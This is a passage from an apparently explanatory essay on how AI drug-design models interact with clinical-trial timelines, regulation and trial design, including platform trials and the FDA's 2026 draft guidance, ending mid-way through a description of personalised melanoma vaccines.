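Zasocitinib also shows how far design methods can advance while a drug is in testing. Nimbus had the compound by 2020. Keiper (2021), writing as the company's chief executive, said in *Selective Allosteric TYK2 Inhibitors* that Phase 2 would begin shortly. The table lists the drug's progress alongside some of the design tools released in the same years.

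| Date | Zasocitinib | New design tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Nimbus has the compound | AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind model, predicts protein shapes with near-laboratory accuracy |
| 2021 | Nimbus prepares for Phase 2 | DeepMind publishes AlphaFold 2's code |
| 2022 | Phase 2 succeeds and Takeda agrees to buy the drug | – |
| 2024 | Phase 3 trials are under way | AlphaFold 3 also predicts how small molecules sit in a protein |
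| 2025 | – | Boltz-2, from MIT and Recursion, also estimates how tightly they bind |
| June 2026 | Takeda reports the win over Sotyktu | – |
| September 2026 | The FDA is reviewing the drug | – |
| March 2027 | The FDA's decision is due | – |

Boltz-2 estimates binding strength far faster than the physics simulations used to discover zasocitinib. A chemist starting the same project today would probably use different tools, but those would also be old by the time the project reached a regulator. At zasocitinib's pace, a compound identified in late 2026 would get its regulatory decision in late 2033.

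### Evidence from an older model's drug

A trial may still be useful for judging today's AI, even though the model that designed the drug is obsolete by the time the results arrive.

A trial success is some evidence about a newer model, but weak evidence. In the earlier example, one approval doubled the odds that a company's method was good, raising the probability from 50% to 67%. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the company's new model shares whatever made the old one good or ordinary, and that otherwise the old record is irrelevant. The approval then raises the probability that the new model is good from 50% to only 55%. The 30% is invented, but any low figure gives a similar result.

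What researchers learn about the disease stays useful much longer. If rentosertib's Phase 3 trial succeeds in 2029, its support for TNIK as a target will help anyone designing a TNIK drug with any model. It could also help a newer drug win approval. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the FDA's June 2026 draft guidance on proving that a drug works, explains that trials of approved drugs in the same class can count as supporting evidence. However, a company can't always legally rely on a competitor's data, especially for drugs made in living cells.

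Patients take the molecule, not the model that designed it. The leukaemia pill imatinib came from the chemistry of the 1990s and was approved in 2001. Its design methods look primitive now, but the drug still works, and Prasad and Makary cite Swedish data showing that it restored patients' life expectancy. A newer model might design a better molecule, and doctors would then switch, but that wouldn't make the old trial's result wrong. Drugs for infections are an exception because germs can become resistant, and an antibiotic that worked in its trial may fail ten years later.

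At Chancellor's pass rates, a company with a drug entering Phase 3 would do better to continue than to start again with a better model. The old drug has about a 50% chance of approval, roughly five years later, while a new drug entering Phase 1 has about a 7% chance and would take about ten years. Even if the better model tripled the new drug's chance to about 20%, the old drug would still be more likely to be approved, and sooner. Another model would also be out before the new drug reached Phase 3, and a company that restarted each time would never finish a trial.

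### Grading new models on old trials

Researchers cannot rerun a trial, but they can use its results to test the forecasts of newer models, at almost no cost and with no risk to patients. They can also test a 2026 model and a 2030 model on the same finished trials to measure progress between versions, because new trials are too slow for this.

As with Mota's model, the danger is that the trial results were in the training data. Researchers can restrict the test to trials whose results came out after the model's training data ended, but each new model leaves fewer usable trials. Companies could also give unpublished results to a neutral organisation that runs the tests and reports only the scores.

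Sealed results also become a less reliable test if developers use them too often. If 20 versions of a model, none with any skill, each guessed the outcomes of 30 trials that were equally likely to succeed or fail, the average version would get 15 right, but the best would typically get about 20 right, or 67%. A developer who submitted all 20 and published only the best score would seem to have a useful model. To prevent this, the organisation would have to limit the number of attempts or replace the trials regularly.

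The supply of trial data is another problem. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. On average, sponsors posted results later than the one-year limit in US law. The posted results are also summaries, but a modeller who wants to know why some patients responded needs records for each patient, and ideally frozen blood samples for measuring proteins that nobody thought to measure during the trial.

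Old trials can test a model's forecasts but not its new designs, because a newly invented molecule has no trial results. If a 2030 model correctly predicts that 40 drugs from the 2020s failed, it has shown that it can recognise bad candidates of the kind people used to test. Shaywitz and colleagues recommend that laboratory models learn from clinical results, but a trial used for training can no longer serve as a test, so developers have to decide which data to hold back.

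### Whether better drugs would make trials faster

Better models might shorten trials. In an interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials would speed up as AI designs better drugs, and guessed, "let's say, they will take one year".

Teslo, a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, argues that this confuses a trial's chance of success, which depends on the drug, with the time it takes to collect the data, which depends on recruiting patients, satisfying regulators and waiting for the disease to run its course. Better molecules improve the chance of success but don't necessarily change how long data collection takes.

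The two variables are less separate than Teslo suggests, because a trial of a drug with a larger effect needs fewer patients. The earlier lung trial, with 84 patients per group and a year of treatment, would take 5 + 12 + 12 = 29 months if hospitals needed five months to get started and could then enrol 14 patients a month. If the drug saved 200 millilitres a year instead of 100, the trial would need only 21 patients per group. Enrolment would take three months, and the whole trial would take 20 months.

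The company could also treat patients for less than a year, because the stronger drug's effect would show sooner. But the difference would have less time to build up, so the company would need more patients again. If the drug's benefit grows steadily and patients vary as much as before, the fastest design takes about 19 months. So doubling the drug's effect saves about ten months but doesn't get the trial down to a year. A shorter trial would also be less likely to reveal harms that develop slowly, as fialuridine's did.

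Amodei's figure is plausible where a trial can measure its endpoint quickly. Psoriasis trials measure the main result at 16 weeks. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech took their Covid vaccine from its first human dose to emergency authorisation in under eight months. This was possible because the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, infections were common enough for the pivotal trial to produce a result within four months, and the companies overlapped the phases. A smaller effect or rarer infections would have slowed the trial. Alzheimer's trials cannot be shortened in this way because the disease worsens over years, and Shaywitz points out that no amount of computing power can make a disease of the nervous system progress faster.

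In a stronger version of Amodei's argument, AI gets so good that a drug is almost certain to work and the trial becomes a formality. Teslo replies that to get that good, a model would first need large amounts of human data, which come from early trials that are themselves slow. The developer would also still have to show a benefit on some endpoint before selling the drug. Showing that benefit can be expensive even when most drugs succeed, as in osteoporosis.

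### The price of a slow endpoint

More than four in five Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, but according to Teslo they typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

They have to be that large because fractures are uncommon even among people with weak bones. The sample-size formula for an outcome that either happens or doesn't is

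n per group = (z_α + z_β)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who have a fracture in the two groups. If 4% of the control group break a bone in three years and the drug prevents 30% of those fractures, p₂ is 2.8%. At 90% power the trial needs about 4,800 people per group, or 9,600 in all, before allowing for dropouts. Of those, only about 330 would have a fracture, and nearly all the information in the trial comes from them.

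Better prediction would save little money on osteoporosis drugs. If a Phase 3 trial costs $750 million on average and 83.7% of trials succeed, companies spend about $900 million on Phase 3 for each success. A perfect model that rejected every failing drug before Phase 3 would lower that to $750 million. Companies would still have to spend that much even when everyone expected the drug to work, so AI could make osteoporosis drugs much better without bringing many more to market.

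### Surrogate endpoints in practice

Such trials would be cheaper if they measured bone density instead, because every patient would contribute information. If the drug raises density by 4 percentage points more than placebo, and patients' changes have a standard deviation of 4 points, the trial needs only about 21 people per group. It could also finish in a year or two.

However, denser bone is not always stronger. In a US trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised the density of women's spines by about 35% but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and the women broke other bones more often. The new bone was brittle. A company that relied on density alone would have ranked fluoride among the best osteoporosis drugs.

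To validate a surrogate, researchers therefore have to compare many trials and check that the drugs that raised bone density most also prevented the most fractures. Showing that patients with low bone density break more bones isn't enough. The comparison requires trials that measured both, and different companies own them. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as an endpoint. It was held up less by the science than by scattered data, a slow and opaque regulatory process, and the lack of much reason for anyone to pay for work that every competitor could use.

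Even a well-validated surrogate endpoint might mislead for a new kind of drug, because the evidence for it comes from drugs that worked in other ways. A bone drug designed for a familiar target is likely to show the same link between surrogate and clinical outcome as earlier drugs. Nobody can be sure of that for a drug with an untried mechanism, and drugs for AI-discovered targets may have such mechanisms.

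US law allows for this uncertainty. The FDA can grant some drugs accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, while traditional approval based on a surrogate requires a validated one. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency prefers endpoints that patients feel, such as fractures or survival, where feasible in its June 2026 draft.

Companies invest more in research when trials can use faster endpoints. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where the FDA accepted short-term surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals, with solid tumours, where it did so in about half. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. The surrogates may not explain the whole gap, because blood cancers differ from solid tumours in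 other ways, such as being easier to sample. Still, companies that can choose among thousands of AI-designed candidates will probably favour diseases where trials give results soon.

### Operation TrialBlazer

On 22 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services launched Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to speed up clinical research in the United States. Most of its measures concern the period before the first patient takes a new drug.

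HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) shows where that time goes. When a company asks the FDA for a meeting before applying to start human trials, an average of 380 days pass between the request and the application. After the FDA's 30-day review, ethics reviews and contracts with hospitals can take up to another 13 months before anyone enrols. In Australia, trials can start within 70 days of the final plan.

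The FDA wants companies to stop submitting data that a Phase 1 trial doesn't need, such as long-term stability tests or details of commercial manufacturing, and estimates that this could save 6 to 12 months. In September the FDA (2026) also opened a pilot programme in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. Applications to join the pilot closed on 30 October. The agency is also considering a rule that a trial at many hospitals should need only one ethics review. Today each hospital may conduct its own. HHS might let doctors search for suitable trials from within a patient's electronic record. Fewer than 5% of cancer patients are treated in a trial, though more than 70% are willing to be.

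If the reforms saved a full year before the application and removed all 13 months of delay after it, a drug would reach patients about two years sooner. That is an optimistic limit, and several of the measures are only proposals. None of them shortens the time Phase 3 trials must follow patients. But the first human trials could also supply the human data that design models lack, so starting them sooner would shorten the time between a model's proposal and evidence from people.

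Teslo would go further and copy Australia, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator is only notified. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites start about twice as fast as American ones. The FDA's separate check does catch some dangerous plans, but a regulator's approval doesn't guarantee safety. Britain's regulator had approved the TGN1412 trial, which put six men in intensive care.

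### One pivotal trial instead of two

TrialBlazer also includes a change to the traditional standard of two successful pivotal trials. A 1997 law already let the FDA accept one trial if other evidence confirmed the result. In February 2026 Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, then head of its centre for biologic drugs, announced that one trial with such confirmatory evidence would be the new default. Both have since left those posts, but the FDA's June draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), keeps the policy. The guidance is not binding and will replace the 1998 version once it is final.

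The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs is a smaller change in practice than it sounds. Kaplan found that the most common number of studies per approval was one from 2017 onwards. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that over half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supporting evidence.

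Prasad and Makary accept the statistical reason for two trials. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck and about a 0.06% chance of passing two. But they argue that researchers can now check whether a drug hits its target and changes the disease's biology, which makes luck a less likely explanation for a positive result. They add that two trials give false comfort if both compare the drug with an outdated treatment, and that reviewers could examine one trial more carefully. They would still ask for a second trial if the drug's mechanism is vague, if the endpoint is a surrogate or short-term, or if the first trial has flaws.

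Critics object to both the policy and the way it was made. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked who was consulted and which data drove the decision. BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026) quotes Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant who has worked on drugs that had a great first study and a worse second one. Richard Pazdur, who briefly headed the FDA's drug centre, retired in December 2025 and cited the policy as one reason.

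Whether one trial is enough depends heavily on how many of the drugs entering pivotal trials really work. Call that share π. With 90% power and a 2.5% chance that a useless drug passes, the probability that a drug works after one positive trial is

P(works | positive) = 0.9π / [0.9π + 0.025(1 − π)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all tested drugs that work and pass. The bottom adds the share that don't work but pass by luck. When two positive trials are required, the chance that a working drug passes falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the chance that an ineffective drug passes falls from 0.025 to 0.000625.

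| Share of tested drugs that work | Chance the drug works after one positive trial | After two positive trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 42% | 96% |
| 10% | 80% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

In the first row, only 20 of 1,000 drugs work. Requiring one trial per drug passes 18 of them along with about 25 that don't work, so most of the approved drugs would be ineffective. Requiring a second trial removes nearly all of the 25 but also rejects two of the 18 that work.

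The typical drug in Phase 3 is closer to the bottom row. If about 55% of drugs pass, as in Chancellor's data, and trials have the power assumed here, roughly 60% of drugs entering Phase 3 work. A single positive trial would then be right about 98% of the time. This strongly supports the new default, as long as drugs entering pivotal trials remain as good as they are now.

AI could raise or lower the share of false successes. If design models produce better candidates, one successful trial becomes even more convincing. But if companies can get thousands of plausible candidates cheaply and rush them into pivotal trials on thin early evidence, a smaller share would work and the share of false successes would rise. Diseases where almost everything has failed are already near the top of the table. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA warns in the draft that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too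 lax for a drug that was unlikely to work before the trial, while a laxer threshold may be acceptable when earlier evidence is strong.

A company could match the certainty of two trials with one larger trial if it lowered the allowed false-alarm risk from 2.5% to about 0.07%. In the lung example, that trial would need about 160 patients per group, slightly fewer than the 168 per group across two trials of 84. It would also pass 90% of working drugs rather than 81%. Califf made a related point about large heart trials, where one trial met the statistical standard of two.

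A second trial still protects against errors that these calculations ignore. If an investigator at one hospital accidentally unblinds patients, or the trial enrols an unusual group, a larger trial with the same flaw will give the same wrong result. A separate trial run by different doctors is less likely to have that flaw. Two trials also usually mean that more people take the drug before approval. A side effect that affects 1 in 500 patients has an 86% chance of appearing at least once among 1,000 treated patients, but only 63% among 500.

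Dropping the second pivotal trial would do little to shorten the version lag, because companies usually run the two at the same time. If Takeda had skipped the smaller of zasocitinib's two pivotal trials, 693 people would have been free to join other trials, but the FDA would have made its decision at about the same time.

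## Testing many candidates with a limited number of patients

The 693 people Takeda could have left free for other trials would matter to other companies, because trial patients are scarce. Design models can propose thousands of candidates for a disease, but only so many patients qualify for a trial and want to join, and only so many hospitals can treat and follow them. In the short run these limits are more or less fixed, and a patient in one drug trial usually can't join another at the same time, so trials compete for patients.

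### How many trials a disease can fill

Few patients are available for trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the lung disease that Insilico hopes to treat with rentosertib. To finish its Phase 3 trial on schedule, Insilico must recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in about two years, or one patient per centre every three and a half months. If 300 centres around the world recruited at that pace, they would enrol about 1,000 patients a year.

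Under the assumptions of the earlier lung example, a trial needs 200 patients per group to detect a saving of 65 millilitres a year with 90% power. The 300 centres could fill two and a half such trials a year if they did nothing else, so testing ten candidates would take four years. Real trials are often larger. Boehringer Ingelheim's FIBRONEER-IPF trial of the pill nerandomilast enrolled 1,177 patients at more than 300 hospitals. *Clinical trial simulations in pulmonary fibrosis*, which describes how patients and carers helped to plan that trial, warns that studies of the disease tend to recruit slowly and lose participants.

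Failed drugs use up the same limited pool of patients. *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Spagnolo and Maher, 2024) lists three drugs (ziritaxestat, pentraxin-2 and pamrevlumab) that looked promising in Phase 2 and then failed in Phase 3. Those Phase 3 trials together enrolled more than 2,300 patients, equivalent to more than two years of recruitment for the 300 centres.

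Common diseases have more patients but also more trials. *A multicenter, real‐world study on effectiveness and safety* counted about 3,250 registered trials of drugs that block PD-1 or PD-L1, two proteins that hold back the immune system's attack on tumours. The 817 trials in Phase 3 would need about 515,000 people, at the average of 630 patients per Phase 3 trial. Some trials never find enough patients. *Unraveling the synergy of radiotherapy and immune checkpoint inhibitors in NSCLC* identified 322 trials that combined such drugs with radiotherapy. Sponsors had suspended, withdrawn or terminated 39 of them, most often because too few patients joined, and another 72 had been recruiting for more than two years.

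Recruitment has also slowed across diseases. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to an essay by Daphne Koller, cites an average recruitment time of about 13 months in 2008–11 and 18 months in 2016–19.

Trial capacity can grow over several years. China accounted for 39% of the trials registered worldwide in 2024, passing the United States for the first time, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *HHS Launches Operation TrialBlazer to Restore US Leadership in Clinical Research* (2026). Whoever controls trial capacity has an advantage until it catches up with the supply of candidates. Scannell told Lubroth that if AI makes one stage of research cheap while others remain bottlenecks, the owners of the bottlenecks may earn more and overall returns may barely change.

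### Crowding onto the same targets

Companies spend much of this budget on drugs that resemble one another. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) reports that 37 targets account for a quarter of the pipeline. There are 208 drugs in development aimed at EGFR, a cancer target, and another 208 aimed at the GLP-1 receptor, the target of the new obesity drugs. PD-1 has 194 and PD-L1 has 191. The number of targets entering the pipeline for the first time fell from about 100 a year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024, even though the number of drugs in development nearly doubled between 2015 and 2024.

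Some of this duplication helps patients. Zasocitinib acts on the same site as Sotyktu and clears more patients' skin. But the second drug for a target is usually far more useful than the two-hundredth. L.E.K. Consulting attributes the crowding to the lower scientific risk of familiar targets. Design models could worsen the crowding because they have the most data on the proteins that companies already pursue.

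### Sharing a control group

When ten companies each run a placebo-controlled trial in the same disease, they recruit ten placebo groups to measure the same thing. A multi-arm trial needs fewer patients because it compares several drugs with one shared control group. A platform trial also has no fixed end, so new drugs can join while others leave.

With 200 patients per group, ten separate trials, each with its own placebo group, need 4,000 patients. One trial with ten drug groups and a shared placebo group needs 2,200. Making the placebo group larger than the drug groups can make the trial more efficient still, because each placebo patient adds information to all ten comparisons and each drug patient to only one.

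To find the best split, suppose there are k drugs, with m patients on each and c patients on placebo. The variance of each comparison is proportional to 1/m + 1/c. Adding one patient to every drug group costs k patients and reduces the variance by about 1/m². Adding those k patients to the placebo group instead reduces it by about k/c². At the best split the two gains are equal, so

c = √k × m

FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), a draft guidance, derives the same rule. If n is the number per group in a separate trial, a shared trial that is equally precise needs

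total = n (1 + √k)² / 2

For ten drugs and n = 200, that is about 132 patients on each drug and 418 on placebo, or about 1,740 in total.

| Design for ten candidates | Patients on each drug | Patients on placebo | Total | Recruitment time at 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate trials | 200 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4.0 years |
| Shared trial, equal groups | 200 | 200 | 2,200 | 2.2 years |
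| Shared trial, larger placebo group | 132 | 418 | about 1,740 | 1.7 years |

Patients may also prefer the shared trial, since their chance of getting placebo falls from 50% to 24%. But fewer people take each drug, so rare side effects are easier to miss. A side effect that affects 1 in 100 people has an 87% chance of appearing at least once among 200 patients, but only a 73% chance among 132.

The saving is also limited, because as k grows the total approaches n/2 patients per drug, which is 100 here instead of 400. Sharing can at most quadruple the number of drugs tested with the same number of patients. For 1,000 candidates, even the best shared trial would need about 106,000 patients.

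### Interim looks

Platform trials need even fewer patients if they check the results before everyone has enrolled. For example, a trial could drop any drug that is doing no better than placebo once half of that drug's patients have results. An ineffective drug has a 50% chance of being dropped under this rule, while a drug as good as the designers expected has only about a 1% chance. If seven of the ten drugs don't work, the rule reduces enrollment by about 230 patients on average.

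Stopping a trial early for success needs more care. If researchers check an ineffective drug's results twice during a trial at the usual 5% threshold, the risk of a false positive rises to about 8%, and with five checks it reaches 14%. Trial designers therefore require much stronger evidence at the early checks.

### RECOVERY, I-SPY 2 and the HEALEY trial

Britain's RECOVERY trial showed how quickly a shared trial can produce a result. Researchers at the University of Oxford enrolled the first hospital patient with Covid-19 on 19 March 2020 and announced on 16 June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. By then 176 hospitals had joined. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to usual care or to one of several drugs, with twice as many patients in usual care as on any one drug. The endpoint was death within 28 days.

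| Drug | Patients on the drug | Patients in usual care | Deaths on the drug | Deaths in usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone | 2,104 | 4,321 | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 1,561 | 3,155 | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Lopinavir–ritonavir | 1,616 | 3,424 | 23% | 22% |
| Azithromycin | 2,582 | 5,181 | 22% | 22% |

Many of the usual-care patients served as controls in more than one comparison. The trial's size mattered too, because a separate trial with 200 patients per group would have detected dexamethasone's benefit only about 10% of the time. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given dexamethasone died, compared with 41.4% of those given usual care. The negative results were also useful, because doctors in many countries were giving patients hydroxychloroquine, one of the drugs that showed no benefit.

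The drugs in RECOVERY already had known side effects, the outcome took four weeks to measure, and one health service ran nearly all the hospitals. A trial of an untested molecule for a slow disease has none of these unusual advantages.

I-SPY 2, an American Phase 2 platform trial that began in 2010, tests drugs on women with high-risk early breast cancer. They take a drug with chemotherapy, and surgery about six months later shows whether any invasive cancer remains. The trial groups patients by tumour subtype and gradually assigns more of them to the drugs that are working in their subtype. Each drug is tested on at most about 120 patients, and it "graduates" if a statistical model estimates at least an 85% chance of success in a 300-patient Phase 3 trial.

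The immunotherapy pembrolizumab was one of the drugs that graduated from I-SPY 2. Among women with triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive subtype, an estimated 60% had no remaining cancer with the drug, compared with 22% without it. Only 69 women in the whole trial had taken it. A Phase 3 trial with 1,174 patients later found that the drug helped them live longer, though its first analysis showed a smaller difference in the share with no remaining cancer, 65% against 51%. The control group in that trial also received carboplatin, which made its chemotherapy stronger than that of the I-SPY 2 controls.

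A combination of carboplatin and veliparib also graduated, with 51% against 26% in the same subtype. In Phase 3, patients did just as well on carboplatin without veliparib. I-SPY 2 had correctly shown that the combination worked, but it could not show which drug was responsible because it had no group on carboplatin alone.

The HEALEY ALS Platform Trial, led from Massachusetts General Hospital, applies the method to ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. For each of its first four drugs, about 120 patients took the drug and 40 took a matching placebo for 24 weeks, and the analysis pooled the placebo groups. The main measure combined survival with the rate at which patients lost everyday abilities. The trial tested the four drugs with about 640 patients, while separate trials with the same precision would have needed about 1,100.

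The first seven drugs in the HEALEY trial all missed the main endpoint. Because the drugs shared a control group, several companies still got clear results in under three years, and fewer patients had to take a placebo. The trial might have missed a small benefit, or one that takes longer than 24 weeks to appear.

### False positives, late arrivals and slow outcomes

Testing more drugs makes it more likely that an ineffective one will pass by chance. If ten ineffective drugs each have a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 22% in separate trials. The expected number of false passes is 0.25 whether the trials are separate or share a placebo group, but with a shared group the false passes tend to occur together. If the placebo patients happen to do badly, every drug looks better than it is. A larger placebo group makes this less likely. With ten drugs, the square-root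 rule makes the placebo group about 3.2 times the size of each drug group, which lowers the correlation between any two comparisons from 0.5 with equal groups to 0.24.

In its June draft, the FDA generally does not ask companies to correct for the number of different drugs in a shared trial, since they would not have to if they ran separate trials. It does expect a correction for several doses or formulations of the same drug, and leaves room for other exceptions when treatments are very closely related. Ten variants of one design could count as closely related. If so, dividing the 2.5% false-positive risk by ten would raise the number of patients needed by about 60%.

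A drug that joins a trial late can look better than it is if it is compared with earlier placebo patients. Suppose placebo patients in the lung trial lose 200 millilitres a year at first, but later ones lose only 150 because general care has improved. Patients on a useless drug that joins late will also lose 150. If half of the drug's controls come from the early period, the controls' average loss is 175, so the drug appears to save 25 millilitres a year.

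The FDA therefore wants the main analysis to use only "concurrently eligible" controls, meaning patients who could have received the drug at the time but were randomly assigned to the control treatment. This reduces the saving. If the ten candidates arrived in five successive pairs, each with its own controls, they would need about 2,900 patients instead of 1,740.

The FDA allows comparisons with earlier controls in rare cases if the company justifies them in advance. *The Revised FDA Draft Guidance on Master Protocols*, a commentary by the statistician Viele (2026), describes two methods. Researchers can treat the early controls as historical data and give them less weight, which works only if control patients' results have stayed stable. Or they can use a drug that was in the trial throughout as a bridge. If drug B saved 100 millilitres compared with early controls, and drug C, added later,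 saves 20 more than B, then C probably saves about 120 compared with control. This assumes that B's advantage over control has stayed the same, even if the patients have changed. Viele prefers the second method because it assumes less.

Blinding also gets harder with more drugs. Fully blinding a ten-drug trial would require each participant to take either one drug and nine placebos or ten placebos. The FDA accepts simpler designs in which patients know which drug they might be getting but not whether they are getting it, though that can bias outcomes that depend on patients' reports.

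Interim looks are less useful in slow diseases because enrolment can end before the results arrive. In the 1,740-patient lung trial, half the patients would have enrolled by about month 10. Their one-year results would be complete by month 22, a month after enrolment ended, so dropping a weak drug then would not reduce the number of patients enrolled. An earlier measurement would help only if it predicted the one-year result, so the problems with surrogate endpoints apply here too.

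Many companies still prefer to run their own trials. In a survey reported in *Barriers and Facilitators of Platform Trials*, 24 of 40 respondents described problems with planning and setup. One said that contracts with several drug companies took longer than for a standard trial, and another said that insurers wanted an end date for an open-ended trial. *Adaptive platform trials in critical care* also reports disputes over data ownership and publication, and says that some funders are not yet comfortable with the design. A company also risks seeing a rival's drug do better under identical conditions. The FDA does not require comparisons between the drugs, but it encourages data-sharing agreements that would allow them. For these reasons, a university or charity often runs the platform, as in the HEALEY trial.

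### What the FDA's 2026 drafts allow

The FDA's June draft guidance on shared protocols replaces one from 2023 and is not binding. It covers platform trials and "basket" trials, which test one drug in several diseases, and accepts both as possible evidence for approval. But the FDA expects the drugs to have been through earlier human testing, and says its advice may not suit first-in-human studies. So the draft helps companies more cheaply test candidates that have passed Phase 1, but does little for the thousands that have not entered it. *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA's revised master protocols guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that a group representing trial sites questioned whether the advice is practical for hospitals.

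A second draft, from January, covers Bayesian methods, which combine new data with earlier evidence. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that a company can define success as

Pr(d > a | data) > c

where d is the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that matters and c is the certainty required, such as 97.5%. Companies can set a and c so that the usual false-alarm risk still holds. If the FDA agrees, they can instead judge the design by other measures, such as its probability of leading to a correct decision. Most successful applications so far have kept the usual risk, according to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026).

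Bayesian methods reduce the number of patients a trial needs mainly by borrowing earlier data. Suppose 30 of 100 control patients improved in an earlier trial, and researchers count them at half weight, as 15 of 50. A new trial could then recruit 50 controls instead of 100. If 20 of the 50 improve, the combined estimate is 35 of 100, or 35%, although the rate among the new patients alone is 40%. If conditions have changed and 40% is right, the borrowed data make the drug look five percentage points better than it is. Ji therefore stresses that companies must justify borrowing in advance, reduce the weight of old data that conflict with new data, and test the design in simulations.

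The FDA considers these methods especially useful for rare diseases and for children, where patients are few. The outside evidence Ji lists, such as previous trials and adult data used for children, all comes from patients. A company that wanted to use its design model's prediction as prior evidence would first have to show how often such predictions had been right.

### Choosing among thousands of candidates

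No trial design can test thousands of candidates, so companies have to choose. If they choose those with the highest predicted benefit, the candidate at the top of a long list will usually be there partly because the model overestimated its benefit. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose a model predicts how much lung capacity each of 1,000 candidates would save. The true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 30 millilitres, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 52. The predictions then have a standard deviation of 60 and a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects. The highest prediction will be about 194 millilitres, but only a quarter of the variance in predictions (30² / 60²) reflects real differences between candidates, so that candidate's expected true effect is about 49 millilitres.

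A company that believed the predicted 194 would plan a trial with 23 patients per group, which would have only a 13% chance of detecting the true effect. An adequate trial would need about 356 per group. The remedy is to multiply each prediction by the fraction that past results support, here a quarter, and to retest the leading candidates with a method whose errors are independent of the model's. Promising Phase 2 results need the same correction and retesting, and the winner's curse probably explains why some lung drugs failed in Phase 3.

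Companies should also avoid filling a trial with near-copies. If each new target has a 20% chance of mattering in the disease, and a molecule for the right target has a 70% chance of working, each candidate has a 14% chance of working. Ten candidates give an average of 1.4 working drugs however the company chooses them, but the chance of getting at least one depends heavily on that choice.

| Ten candidates | Chance that at least one works |
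|---|---|
| Ten molecules for one target | 20% |
| Two molecules for each of five targets | 63% |
| One molecule for each of ten targets | 78% |

Testing several near-identical molecules makes more sense when the target is proven and the main uncertainty is the molecule. For an unproven target, a company can test one molecule first and keep the others in reserve.

Evidence from outside the design model can raise the 20%. Deep Phenotype cites a 2024 analysis in which drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if their targets had genetic support, meaning that natural variants of the target's gene affect people's risk of the disease. AstraZeneca imposed stricter checks on its targets, on how much drug reached the tissue and on which patients it enrolled. The share of its candidates that completed Phase 3 successfully then rose from 4% to 19%, though other changes at the company may have contributed.

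Small early trials are another way to choose among candidates. Suppose a disease has 4,000 patients available for trials and each candidate has the 14% chance above. A 30-patient trial measures whether a drug changes a marker of the disease, and 80% of working drugs pass it, along with 25% of the others.

| Use of 4,000 patients | Candidates in large trials | Working drugs found, on average |
|---|---|---|
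| Separate large trials | 10 | 1.3 |
| One large trial with shared control | 28 | 3.5 |
| Small trials of 50 candidates, then a shared trial | 16 | 4.9 |
| The same, if the marker is useless | 16 | 2.0 |

The small trials are worth running only if the marker has enough predictive validity. If it has none, they waste 1,500 patients, and the company does worse than if it had gone straight to the shared trial.

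Small trials are most useful if they also measure whether the drug blocked its target. If the target was blocked but the disease marker didn't change, the company can drop all the similar molecules it had in reserve. If the drug failed to block the target, the next molecule for that target is worth testing in a trial.

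## Approving a design method instead of each variant

Some treatments can't have their own trials because each version is made for one person. For example, a vaccine built from the mutations in one woman's tumour is useless to anybody else. Researchers can still test the procedure that makes these vaccines by randomly assigning patients to get either the vaccine it makes for them or a placebo, then comparing the two groups. If a regulator approves the procedure, doctors can give later patients versions that nobody has tested in a trial.

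Regulators already do something similar with the flu vaccine. Manufacturers change its strains in most years, and the FDA doesn't ask for a new trial of whether it prevents flu, because the manufacturing process and the way the vaccine acts stay the same. Its effectiveness still varies a lot from season to season. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that it prevented about 10% of flu cases that needed a doctor in 2004–05 and about 60% in 2010–11.

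### From a tumour to a vaccine

Merck and Moderna's intismeran autogene is for people whose surgeons have completely removed a melanoma, a skin cancer that often comes back. Melanoma cells carry mutations that alter some of their proteins. Fragments of these altered proteins, called neoantigens, can appear on the cell's surface, where T cells may recognise them as foreign and attack. *Individualized mRNA Vaccines in Melanoma* describes four steps for making a vaccine that provokes this attack:

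1. A laboratory sequences DNA from the patient's tumour and blood, and software lists the mutations that occur only in the tumour.
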